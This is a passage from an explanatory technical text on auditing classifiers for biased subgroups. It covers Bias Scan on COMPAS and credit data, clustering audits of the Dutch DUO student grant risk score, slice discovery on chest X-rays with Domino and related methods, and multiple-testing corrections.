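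An attribute with five values has 31 non-empty sets of values, so four such attributes give 31⁴ = 923,521 subgroups, and a fifth raises the total to nearly 29 million. Simple "and" rules on the same four attributes would give only 1,296. Searching the larger family lets the scan combine weak evidence from several related groups, but it requires a shortcut.

The shortcut works on one attribute at a time. In the following invented example, every borrower has a predicted probability of 0.6, and the scan searches for predictions that are too low.

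| Region | Borrowers | Repaid | Added to the score at *q* = 1.83 | Score of this region and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 40 (80%) | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| East | 100 | 70 (70%) | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| South | 100 | 62 (62%) | −3.0 | 4.2 |
| West | 150 | 84 (56%) | −9.9 | 1.3 |

For a fixed *q*, the score is a sum over people, so each region adds or subtracts the same amount regardless of which other regions are in the set. The best set for that *q* therefore contains every region that adds to the score. A region whose borrowers repaid more often than predicted adds to the score when *q* is just above 1, but subtracts from it once *q* passes a limit specific to that region. The scan orders the regions by this limit, from highest to lowest. As *q* rises, regions drop out from the bottom of the list, so the best set is always an unbroken run of regions from the top.

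The scan therefore checks at most four sets instead of all 15. The highest-scoring set is north and east together, with a score of 5.9 at *q* = 1.83. Southern borrowers also repaid slightly more often than predicted, but including them lowers the score because a single *q* has to fit the whole subgroup.

### The full search

With several attributes, the scan repeats this step:

1. Start with every value of every attribute.
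2. Pick an attribute at random and remove any restriction on it, keeping the restrictions on the others.
3. Find the best set of values for that attribute.
4. Move to another attribute, and continue until going through all of them brings no improvement.
5. Start again from randomly chosen sets of values, and keep the best subgroup from all the runs.

The third step is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring set of values for that attribute while the others stay fixed. The search as a whole can still miss the highest-scoring subgroup, because it can stop at a local optimum, where no change to a single attribute would raise the score.

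Suppose a classifier predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. There are 100 people in each combination of race and sex, and 70 of the black women and 70 of the white men repay, but only 30 of the black men and 30 of the white women. Exactly half of women, men, black people and white people repay, so changing either attribute alone can't raise the scan's score above zero, and the first run stops immediately. A run that happened to start with only women would find black women at the next step, with a score of 8.2. The scan therefore needs random restarts, but a finite number of them can't guarantee that it finds the highest-scoring subgroup.

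### Whether the highest score could be chance

Kearns and colleagues object that auditing all possible subgroups, as Zhang and Neill do, creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. In the example of 50 borrowers, if the predictions were right, at least 40 would repay only about once in 450 times. Seeing 40 repay is therefore good evidence that the predictions are wrong for a group chosen in advance. But among 923,521 subgroups, more than a thousand could show a result this unlikely by chance.

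Zhang and Neill use simulation to account for the number of subgroups searched. They generate a new outcome for each person at random, using the predicted probability, so the predictions are right by construction. They then run the whole scan on the simulated outcomes, record the highest score, and repeat the process many times. The highest score in the real data is significant at the 5% level if at most 5% of the simulated scores reach it. This works because each simulated score is also the highest from a search over all the subgroups.

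The family is smaller than the objection implies when attributes have few values. A family of 923,521 subgroups has a VC dimension of at most 19, which is the VC dimension of the linear thresholds that Kearns and colleagues searched in their experiment. The objection is stronger for an attribute such as postcode. With 1,000 postcodes, the VC dimension is about 1,000 because the scan can choose any set of them, so it can pick out the places where people happened to repay more often than predicted.

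Simulation limits false alarms, but the scan may still draw a subgroup's boundaries wrongly or misestimate its bias. When Zhang and Neill held out half of each of several datasets, the significant subgroups were biased in the same direction in the held-out half, but less strongly. The scan can also subtract a penalty from the scores of subgroups with complicated definitions, which makes it less likely to add conditions that fit only chance patterns.

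Kearns and colleagues also point out that Zhang and Neill gave no formal analysis of their method. Ravishankar and colleagues later supplied part of one. They prove that for large datasets, if the predictions are right, the highest score exceeds

0.202*M* + 0.523*z*√*M*

with at most the chosen probability. Here *M* is the number of distinct combinations of attributes in the file, and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of people, whereas the score of a truly biased subgroup grows in proportion to its size. With enough data, the scan will therefore detect any bias of the kind it assumes.

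The threshold is conservative, however. With 100 combinations it is about 29, but Zhang and Neill found two subgroups significant by simulation with scores of 24.5 and 16.0.

### What the first scans found

Zhang and Neill tested the scan in 2017 on synthetic data with four attributes of six values each. They raised the odds of the outcome about 4.5-fold for 100 people, left the predictions unchanged, and then tried to identify those people. For comparison, they used lasso, a regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero, to look for combinations of two, three or four attributes that predicted the residuals. They tuned both methods to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

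Lasso detected the bias more often than the scan when all 100 affected people shared one combination of two or three values. The scan did better when the researchers spread the bias over several related combinations. With eight combinations of three values, the scan found 75% of the affected people on average, and 80% of the people it returned were affected. Lasso's figures were 35% and 45%. The eight combinations came from choosing two values for each of three attributes, so together they formed the kind of rectangular subgroup the scan looks for.

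Zhang and Neill then scanned 6,172 records from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had published the data in 2016 and argued that COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Zhang and Neill used logistic regression to convert each score into a probability. After the first scan, they refitted the predictions to account for prior offences and scanned again.

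| Scan | Subgroup | Defendants | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| First | No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Second | Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Second | Women charged with misdemeanours, with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The predictions were too high for defendants with no prior offences and for the women, so the score harms those two groups. The researchers didn't detect significant predictive bias by race.

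The *p*-value was below 0.005 for the young men but 0.035 for the women. The women's subgroup is also oddly defined, since there is no obvious reason why the tool would overestimate the risk for women with a score of 3 but not for those with a score of 4. The scan probably left out the scores at which more women happened to reoffend.

This result used the complexity penalty. Without it, the women's subgroup was also defined by race and prior offences, and the young men's by race and COMPAS score. The penalty simplified both definitions but lowered the women's score only from 17.0 to 16.0 and the young men's only from 28.6 to 24.5.

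Zhang and Neill also audited a lasso model that predicted whether borrowers would fall seriously behind on their debts within two years. The scan found 825 people who were using more than 15% of their credit limit and had been late with payments by one, two and three months on separate occasions. The model gave them an average risk of 90%, but only 79% fell seriously behind. They made up 1.7% of the data set but 470 of the 496 people the model ranked as riskiest. Multiplying their predicted odds by a constant to correct the bias reduced the 470 to 286, so the error had changed who ranked as riskiest, even though the group really was high-risk.

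Bias Scan is now part of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. A demonstration notebook for AIF360 trains a logistic regression on COMPAS data and scans its predictions for 1,584 other defendants. The scan finds 169 women recorded as non-Caucasian, for whom the model predicted a reoffending rate of 44% when the actual rate was 33%. Their score is 3.3, compared with 1.2 for women as a whole.

The notebook describes such subgroups as guaranteed to have the highest score, but Zhang and Neill claim only that the search finds the most biased subgroup approximately. The notebook also doesn't test for significance. Its five attributes form 1,323 possible subgroups, so a score of 3.3 may well be due to chance.

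A scan can correctly identify the subgroup whose predictions are wrong without identifying the subgroup whose training data were biased. Ravishankar and colleagues trained models on COMPAS records after oversampling white women who had reoffended, then scanned the models' predictions on unaltered records. With a random forest, the scan recovered the white women almost exactly. With a logistic regression, the overlap between the subgroup it found and white women levelled off at about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. The regression had no term for the combination "white and female", so it spread the bias over all women and all white people.

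### Comparing a protected class with its counterpart

Bias Scan compares a group's outcomes only with the predictions for that group, so it doesn't directly test whether black defendants fare worse than similar defendants who aren't black. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) introduces Conditional Bias Scan to test this. The auditor names a protected class, such as black defendants, and the scan searches for the subgroup of that class that differs most from the equivalent people outside the class. Black men, for example, are compared with men who aren't black.

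The scan covers two kinds of fairness. Separation requires that people with the same true outcome receive the same predictions or decisions whether or not they belong to the protected class. Sufficiency requires that people with the same prediction or decision have the same outcomes, regardless of membership. Applying each to predicted probabilities and to yes-or-no recommendations gives four versions of the scan.

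| Scan | What it compares | Among people with the same attributes and |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, predictions | Predicted probability | the same true outcome |
| Separation, recommendations | Decision | the same true outcome |
| Sufficiency, predictions | True outcome | the same predicted probability |
| Sufficiency, recommendations | True outcome | the same decision |

The second scan looks for gaps in error rates, for example, and the third for failures of calibration by group.

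The auditor first has to estimate what would happen to members of the protected class if membership made no difference. To do this, Boxer and colleagues train a model on non-members only. They weight each non-member by *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the probability that someone with the same attributes belongs to the class. If a set of attributes describes 300 members and 100 non-members, *e* is 0.75 and each non-member gets a weight of 3, so the 100 count as 300. The weighted non-members then have the same mix of attributes as the members.

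The scan uses the model's estimates in place of the classifier's predictions and searches the protected class for the subgroup that departs most from those estimates. If the model is wrong, the scan may miss a real bias or report one that doesn't exist.

To test significance, the auditor shuffles who belongs to the protected class and repeats the whole procedure on each shuffled dataset. One scan of the COMPAS data, with 150 runs of the search, takes about 90 seconds, so a thousand shuffles would take 25 hours if run one after another. Each protected class needs its own test.

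Boxer and colleagues compared the four scans with GerryFair and with Kim and colleagues' search for multiaccuracy. They used real COMPAS attributes with simulated outcomes and predictions, and made the predictions too high for part of a protected class. To measure success, they divided the number of people in both the true subgroup and the one found by the number in at least one of them.

All four scans recovered the subgroup more accurately than the two competitors, but the advantage largely disappeared when the bias affected the whole protected class. The competitors use regressions to look for patterns, and regressions are poorly suited to small combinations of values. Their designers also meant them to help correct a classifier as well as audit it. Boxer and colleagues had to modify both to search for bias in only one direction.

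Separation scans can also flag a group whose predictions are accurate. In another simulation, part of the protected class reoffended more often than its counterpart, and the predictions correctly reflected this. The separation scans still flagged the group, although the sufficiency scan for predictions did not. This happened because when more people in a group reoffend, even its non-reoffenders tend to receive higher predictions. An auditor who reports a separation scan's result should therefore also report how often the outcome occurs in each group.

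The same conflict appears in the real COMPAS data. Boxer and colleagues counted scores of 5 or more as a recommendation of "high risk". Among black defendants who didn't reoffend, the separation scan for recommendations found that men were the most affected. The tool wrongly flagged 44% of these men as high-risk, against 19% of other men who didn't reoffend. For both sexes together, the figures were 42% for black defendants and 20% for others, so the scan found a gap of 25 percentage points where an audit of race alone would have found 22. The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against black defendants. Earlier researchers had reached both conclusions about black defendants as a whole.

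The two kinds of scan found bias against opposite age groups. The separation scan found bias against defendants under 25 arrested for felonies. Among people arrested for felonies who didn't reoffend, the tool flagged 55% of those under 25 as high-risk, against 29% of older defendants. The sufficiency scan found that the flag overstated the risk of older men with at most five prior offences, relative to younger men with similar records. Of the older men flagged, 52% reoffended, against 67% of the younger men flagged.

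All these scans count a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, the data overstate how often that group reoffends. A score that overstates the group's risk to the same extent will match the recorded outcomes, so Bias Scan will not flag it.

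## Grouping similar people or images and comparing the groups

Clustering puts people with similar records together, whereas the searches described so far look for the attribute values that define a badly treated group. The auditor then compares how the classifier treats each cluster. The records don't need to include protected attributes, and the auditor doesn't need to suspect any particular group. But a cluster has no readable definition, so the auditor still has to find out who its members are.

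### Splitting the cluster with the most varied treatment

Ordinary clustering ignores the classifier's decisions, so its clusters may be unrelated to how the classifier treats people. Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering uses those decisions to choose which cluster to examine more closely. Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published the method in 2021 to study recommendation systems. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for audits. The auditor first chooses a minimum cluster size and a bias measure, such as 1 for each person refused and 0 for each person accepted. The method then works as follows.

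1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one where the bias measure has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split that cluster in two according to its members' features.
4. Keep the split if both parts reach the minimum size, and otherwise leave the cluster whole.
5. Return to step 2 until no cluster is left to try.

The published pseudocode also requires one of the two parts to have an average bias at least as high as the original cluster's. This condition never prevents a split, because the original cluster's average lies between the averages of its parts.

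For a yes-or-no decision, the standard deviation is √(*r*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the refusal rate in the cluster. The standard deviation is 0.5 if the classifier refuses half of the members, 0.3 if it refuses a tenth, and zero if it treats them all alike. The method therefore keeps dividing clusters in which the classifier refuses some members and accepts others.

For numerical features, the split uses k-means, which places two centres and assigns each person to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and reassigns people, repeating both steps until the assignments stop changing. For categorical features such as type of education, the split uses k-modes, where each centre takes its members' most common value for each feature, and a person's distance from a centre is the number of features on which the two differ.

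The classifier's decisions determine which cluster to split, but not where to split it. This can be an advantage. For example, if a classifier accepts only black men and white women, a regression on race and sex detects no disparity, but a clustering that first separated men from women could then separate black women from white women. If the data also included twenty features unrelated to the decisions, however, most splits would be based on those features instead.

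Differences between clusters can also be due to chance in the records used to form them. Holstege and colleagues therefore hold back a fifth of the records, assign each one to the cluster with the nearest centre, and test whether each cluster's rate differs from the rate outside it.

### The Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch government agency that pays student grants, gave a grant to students who lived away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. The score depended mainly on three features:

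score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The adjustment was at most 30 points and depended on discrepancies in the student's registered age and on how long they had lived away from home. The table shows the scores of students aged 21 or 22 without an adjustment. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

| Distance from parents | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
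|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 126 | 116 | 105 | 84 |
| 5–10 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 50–500 km | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

Two students of the same age who lived equally far from their parents could fall on different sides of the threshold because one attended a vocational school and the other a university. DUO's staff could investigate anyone but mostly investigated students with high scores. More than 350,000 students received a score over the years.

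Holstege and colleagues obtained DUO's records for 248,649 students in 2014 and 50,233 in 2019. They focused on 2014, the last year in which students at every level of education received the grant. They left out 34,050 students who had no risk score, for example because their distance from their parents was unknown, and clustered the remaining 214,599 by type of education, age band and distance band. Their bias measure was whether the rule classed a student as high risk. They couldn't measure how often the rule was wrong, because DUO had checked only 3,179 of the students in their data.

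The method returned three clusters. The last column comes from official statistics that the clustering did not use.

| Typical members | Students | Share | High risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional students | 123,203 | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 16% | 50% | 41% |

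In the 42,920 held-out records, the rule classed 49.5% of the vocational cluster as high risk, against 14.0% of everyone else. The cluster's rate is 30 points above the overall rate of 19.7%. Multiplying that gap by the cluster's 16% share of the records gives a weighted gap of 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048. The higher professional cluster differed from the other students by only 2 points, but this was also statistically significant because so many records make even very small differences detectable.

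The 2019 data produced two clusters, partly because most students in higher education had lost the grant by then. The rule classed 46% of the first cluster and 17% of the second as high risk. An estimated 36% of the first cluster and 14% of the second had a non-European migration background.

### What only the official statistics could show

The clustering used the same three features as the rule. The rule added points for living near one's parents and multiplied the total by a higher factor for vocational students, so anyone who had the rule could have predicted that a cluster of vocational students living near their parents would have high scores. The clustering did show how large that group and its gap were, and it would have been more informative if the auditors hadn't known the rule.

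It could not show that the rule disadvantaged people of a particular origin. To check this, DUO asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, for the number of students from each background. The office released totals for each combination of education, age and distance, rounded to the nearest ten, without identifying individuals. There are 160 possible combinations, leaving out unknown distances. All students with the same combination fall into the same cluster, so Holstege and colleagues could add up the totals to estimate how many students of each background were in each cluster.

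In the worst-treated cluster, 59% of students had a Dutch or European background. Based on the percentages in the table, about 65% of students with a non-European background were in the other two clusters. The gap between clusters is therefore a poor estimate of the gap between people of different origins. Applying the weighted estimator to each cluster's make-up gives high-risk rates of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for the others, a gap of roughly 10 points. This estimate assumes that origin is unrelated to risk class within a cluster. The totals for all 160 combinations would allow a better estimate.

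The disparity was already known when Holstege and colleagues ran the clustering. Algorithm Audit, the non-profit where several of them work, had done an earlier audit using the official statistics. In 2024 the Dutch education minister announced a €61 million compensation plan and apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had disadvantaged a protected group.

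The second audit tested whether clustering would have pointed to the same problem without data on origin. Clustering would have given an auditor good reason to ask who the vocational students living near their parents were. Holstege and colleagues agree that the method can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself and offer it as a starting point for human experts.

### Clustering what has no columns

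Auditors can't sort photographs or written comments by columns such as age or education, but they can cluster them by their embeddings to look for groups on which a classifier fails. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes for each item, with similar items getting similar numbers. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, can compute embeddings for both pictures and phrases.

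The simplest way to make such a clustering sensitive to errors is to append the classifier's loss to each embedding as one more number. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other numbers outweigh the loss. Their method, Domino, instead uses a mixture model that explicitly represents the errors.

Each slice *j* in the mixture has a mixing weight *π*ⱼ, which is the probability that a picture comes from it. Within the slice, the embeddings follow a bell curve with density *N*ⱼ(*z*), and the true labels and the classifier's predictions have their own proportions, *P*ⱼ(*y*) and *P̂*ⱼ(*ŷ*). A picture's membership in the slice is

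*m*ⱼ = *π*ⱼ *N*ⱼ(*z*) [*P*ⱼ(*y*) *P̂*ⱼ(*ŷ*)]^*γ* / (the sum of the same product over all slices)

The setting *γ* controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. The fitting procedure alternates between calculating every picture's memberships and using them to update the slices. At each update,

*π*ⱼ = average of *m*ⱼ over all pictures

The mixing weight is therefore the slice's estimated share, in the same sense as for any other soft membership function.

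A high *γ* can almost completely override the embedding. Suppose two slices have equal weights and the same mix of true labels. A picture's embedding is four times as likely under the first slice as under the second, but the classifier's prediction for that picture occurs in 30% of the first slice and 60% of the second.

| *γ* | Membership in the first slice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.004 |

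At *γ* = 10, the formula counts each label and prediction ten times, so the factor of two in the predictions becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the memberships are no longer ordinary probabilities. Eyuboglu and colleagues use this setting in their experiments, and advise lowering *γ* if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier performs well on them.

Domino fits 25 slices and returns those where the proportions of true labels and predictions differ most. If 80% of the X-rays in a slice show a collapsed lung but the classifier finds one in only 30%, the slice ranks high. A slice with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives would have no difference. Domino therefore starts each slice with images that nearly all have the same true label and the same prediction, to keep the two kinds of error apart.

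Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, a classifier did badly on at least one known slice because the slice was rare in the training data, had unreliable labels or contradicted a misleading correlation. Domino found the known slices in 36% of the settings, and no earlier method exceeded 23%.

For misleading correlations in photographs, however, Domino did worse than sorting the pictures by true label and prediction, probably because such slices largely coincide with one type of error. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, the cases it misses are mostly those without drains, so clustering adds little.

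Domino also proposes a name for each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, subtracts the average for their most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. In the tests on photographs, its first choice was the slice's true name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. The true name was among its top ten phrases about half the time, so a person still has to look at the pictures.

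An audit for discrimination also depends on whether the embedding separates the affected people from others. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings learned from web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether this makes some under-represented groups harder to find.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a simplified version of Domino on 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and searched for groups on which it performed poorly. Their version forms the groups from CLIP's embeddings and the classifier's predictions, leaving the true labels out of the mixture model, so a hospital could also use it on new X-rays that nobody has diagnosed.

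The researchers compared the 15 groups found this way with groups defined by metadata, such as sex, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray. Sensitivity is the fraction of enlarged hearts that the classifier detects, and specificity is the fraction of other cases that it labels negative.

| | Discovered groups | Groups defined by metadata |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
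| Cases with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

The differences by sex were tiny, with an accuracy of 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women. Accuracy was 0.83 for black patients and 0.87 for white patients. The classifier detected 60% of the enlarged hearts among black patients and 43% among white patients, but it also raised more false alarms for black patients.

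To interpret the groups, the researchers checked which metadata were unusually common in each. The angle of the X-ray was most strongly associated with group membership, since frontal and side views rarely ended up in the same group. Sex was mildly associated with five groups, and the only racial or ethnic category significantly associated with any group was "Pacific Islander". Some groups had no clear explanation. Two had similar profiles, dominated by medical devices such as tubes, but the classifier's sensitivity differed by 24 points between them.

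*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported that groups found in the same collection aligned poorly with sex, age and ethnicity. An auditor looking for discrimination could therefore find groups defined by camera angle or medical device instead. These groups may still be useful, because if one hospital's patients more often have X-rays taken at an angle the classifier handles poorly, they will receive worse predictions.

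The method found groups that the researchers had planted. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, more often to those with enlarged hearts, and trained a new classifier on the altered X-rays. Without information about either mark, the method separated X-rays with both marks, only the tag, only the lines, and neither. The researchers meant the marks to be easy to find, so this result doesn't show that the method would find a subtler group.

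### Group A5 and its positive predictions

The largest gap in the chest X-ray study was in group A5, where the classifier had an accuracy of 0.61, a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. These figures mostly result from how the method formed the group.

A group that contains only positive predictions has a sensitivity of 1 and, if any of them are wrong, a specificity of 0, just as the people a classifier refuses always have an acceptance rate of zero. A5 is very nearly such a group. Its defining feature was high predicted scores, and Bissoto and colleagues found no patient characteristic or image property that explained it.

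The accuracy of such a group equals the fraction of its members who have the disease. In A5, about 61% do, so the accuracy is 0.61 × 0.98 + 0.39 × 0.02 = 0.61. The rounded figures for the whole test set (accuracy 0.87, sensitivity 0.47, specificity 0.94) imply that about 15% of the X-rays show an enlarged heart and about 58% of positive predictions are right. This 58% is the useful comparison for A5, and it shows that the positive predictions there are about as reliable as the classifier's positive predictions overall.

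A5 also had a low ROC AUC, 0.67 against 0.86 overall, so the classifier ranked its members poorly. Grouping people by their scores also produces a lower AUC within groups than overall, because it removes the easiest comparisons, those between people with very high and very low scores. For example, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an AUC of 0.83 over everyone, but only 0.72 among people who score above 0.5.

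Two other results support this reading. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, most of the groups had different characteristics, but one again consisted of positive predictions, with an accuracy of 0.61, a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.10. In the 2025 paper, raising *γ*, the weight on the predictions, widened the gaps in accuracy. High settings also made the groups less pure, meaning fewer of their members shared the same known attribute. The researchers chose *γ* = 10 for the X-rays because purity fell sharply just above that value.

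The 2025 paper also applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, with *γ* set to 50, and found a group with an accuracy of 5%. The group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so nearly all of its errors must have been false positives. When malignant lesions are rare, most positive predictions are wrong whoever the patients are, so any group made up of them will have a very low accuracy.

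An auditor can check for this by setting *γ* to zero, which forms the groups from the embeddings alone, and seeing which gaps remain. Some may well remain. One discovered group was mostly men with a high body mass index, and the classifier detected only 10% of their enlarged hearts, although the margin of error was also about 10 points. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors examine such patients' X-rays themselves instead of relying on the classifier.

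They also investigated the group with the second-lowest accuracy, where many of the X-rays showed pacemakers. After they retrained the classifier to do better on this group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 X-rays labelled for pacemakers. This suggests the group revealed a real weakness, but with only 200 X-rays, the improvement could be due to chance.

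### Searching for groups that a person can recognise

A group is coherent if its members have something recognisable in common. Purity measures this only for recorded attributes. Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness, which needs no such records. They link each picture to the pictures with the most similar embeddings, then divide the number of links that stay within the group by the number of members. If a group of 100 pictures has 1,000 outgoing links and 600 of them lead to other members, its compactness is 6.

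Their search chooses a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each picture to maximise

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ + *λ* Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

subject to a limit on the total weight. Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the classifier's loss on picture *i*, and *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if picture *i* links to picture *j*. The first term favours errors, the second favours compact slices, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

In one experiment, a classifier had to tell whether people in photographs had blond hair. It correctly classified 76% of all blond people but only 34% of those in the slice the search returned. The search had no information about sex, but a random sample of pictures from this slice showed only men, so an auditor could quickly recognise the group as blond men. Accuracy on Domino's slice was almost the same, at 35%, but that slice mixed men and women.

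The search also worked on text, where it found a slice of online comments that people had labelled toxic but a classifier often missed. The classifier caught 61% of all the toxic comments but only 25% of those in the slice. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole toxic category, and it described the first ten as defending marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments and agreed. On chest X-rays, by contrast, the slices were coherent because all the sampled pictures had the same viewing angle.

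Auditors can also find recognisable groups by starting with a description. Zhang and colleagues get phrases from language models and score how well each object in a picture fits each phrase. Some phrases, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", come from general knowledge of what makes a task difficult. Others come from captions that a second model writes for a sample of the pictures.

The method checks that errors become more common as the match score rises, but a description can pass on little evidence. The method sorts the objects by match score, fits a straight line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows, and keeps the description if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2. If a window contains five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, and the detector fails only on the two with the highest scores, the slope is 30, so two failures are enough to pass. Larger windows reduce this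 problem. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes its descriptions from the classifier itself. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then use only those predictions to choose a label. The method collects the classifier's errors, finds the concepts that most affect its decisions, and fits a mixture model to the classifier's predictions of those concepts. It names each slice after the concepts that, if altered, would most change who belongs to it.

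The main results for all three methods use precision at 10, which is the fraction of a discovered slice's ten strongest members that belong to the known slice.

| Method | Test | Precision at 10 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Misleading correlations | 47% | Domino, 36% |
| Yu and colleagues | Rare slices | 61% | Domino, 53% |
| Yu and colleagues | Unreliable labels | 61% | Domino, 52% |
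| Zhang and colleagues | Objects in photographs | 73% | Best competitor, 63% |
| Konforti and colleagues | Faces | 92% | Domino, 63% |

The table cannot be used to rank the three methods because their tests differ too much. Zhang and colleagues' test is also easier than a real audit. They removed every error outside the slices their experts had defined, so a search that finds any concentration of errors has probably found one of those slices.

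Precision at 10 also covers only the ten strongest members of a group. In the test on faces, 92% of these members belonged to the known slice, but only 66% of all members did. An auditor who looked at the ten clearest examples and then reported the whole group's size would overstate how many people of that kind the classifier had failed.

Names that come from an outside model can be wrong in ways that matter for discrimination. For one group of women's faces, Domino's suggestions included "man", and another naming method suggested "native". Konforti and colleagues' names avoid this problem because they refer to concepts that the classifier used. In a test with photographs of birds, for example, the classifier tended to mistake land birds for water birds when they appeared over water. The background alone couldn't explain these errors, because the classifier got about 80% of land birds over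 water right. The concept predictions suggested a more specific cause, that the classifier had misjudged the birds' size.

Few deployed classifiers are concept bottleneck models, however. An auditor could train one to imitate the classifier, but the slice names would then describe the imitation's mistakes. The method also clusters only errors, so every slice has an error rate of 100%, and its size is a number of errors rather than a share of the population. To calculate a gap, the auditor has to turn the slice's name into a membership function, apply it to everyone in the file and count the people the classifier got right.

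## Testing whether a found subgroup is real

Once a found subgroup has a membership function, an auditor can calculate its gap. If the auditor does this on the records used for the search, the result will probably be larger than the true gap, because a search tends to select groups whose gaps in those records are large partly by chance.

Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants and treats every group alike. A group that makes up 5% of a file of 2,000 records has 100 members. The standard error of its acceptance rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. An auditor who tests 1,000 such groups at the 5% level will flag about 50 of them, although the classifier discriminates against none. If the groups overlap little, the lowest acceptance rate will typically be about 34%, so the search will return a group with an apparent gap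 of about 16 points.

Searching for the worst-affected group also exaggerates real gaps, because among groups with similar true gaps, the one that chance has made look worst ranks first. In an audit of a language model's wrong answers, reported in *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) split 115 questions into two sets and compared error rates for 34 properties of the questions. Only one property stood out in the first set, where questions with that property had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions. In the second set, the difference was 5 percentage points.

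### Correcting for the number of groups

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so with 1,000 groups an auditor flags a group only if its result is significant at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 5%, but it widens the margin for a group of 100 from about 10 points to about 20. The auditor's chance of detecting a group of that size with a true acceptance rate of 35% falls from about 86% with a single test to about 13% with the correction.

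Bissoto and colleagues used this correction when they compared each group of chest X-rays with all the others. With 15 comparisons, it widens the margins by half. However, it accounts only for chance, so it can't show that the method had produced most of the gap in group A5.

Bonferroni also treats "women over 60" and "women over 61" as two separate chances of a false flag, although the groups share nearly all their members. A permutation test takes this overlap into account. The auditor shuffles the decisions among the applicants thousands of times and has to repeat the whole search for every shuffle, recording the largest gap across the whole family. The auditor then compares each real gap with these largest gaps, as in the simulations for Bias Scan. The gaps need to be on a common scale, such as multiples of their standard errors, or the largest values will all come from the smallest groups.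 If the 1,000 rules were near copies of only ten distinct groups, the margin would be about 14 points instead of 20.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni because it limits the expected fraction of flags that are false to a tolerated level *q*. The auditor sorts the *p*-values of all *L* groups from smallest to largest, finds the last position *r* where the *p*-value is at most *qr*/*L*, and flags the first *r* groups. With five *p*-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6 and *q* at 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the auditor flags the first three groups. Bonferroni at the 5% level would flag only the first.

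### Searching and testing on different records

An auditor can avoid correcting for the search by searching half of the file and testing the subgroup found there on the other half. In the example, the second half contains about 50 members of the group, so the margin is 14 points. That is narrower than the 20-point margin from the Bonferroni correction, even though the test uses half as many records.

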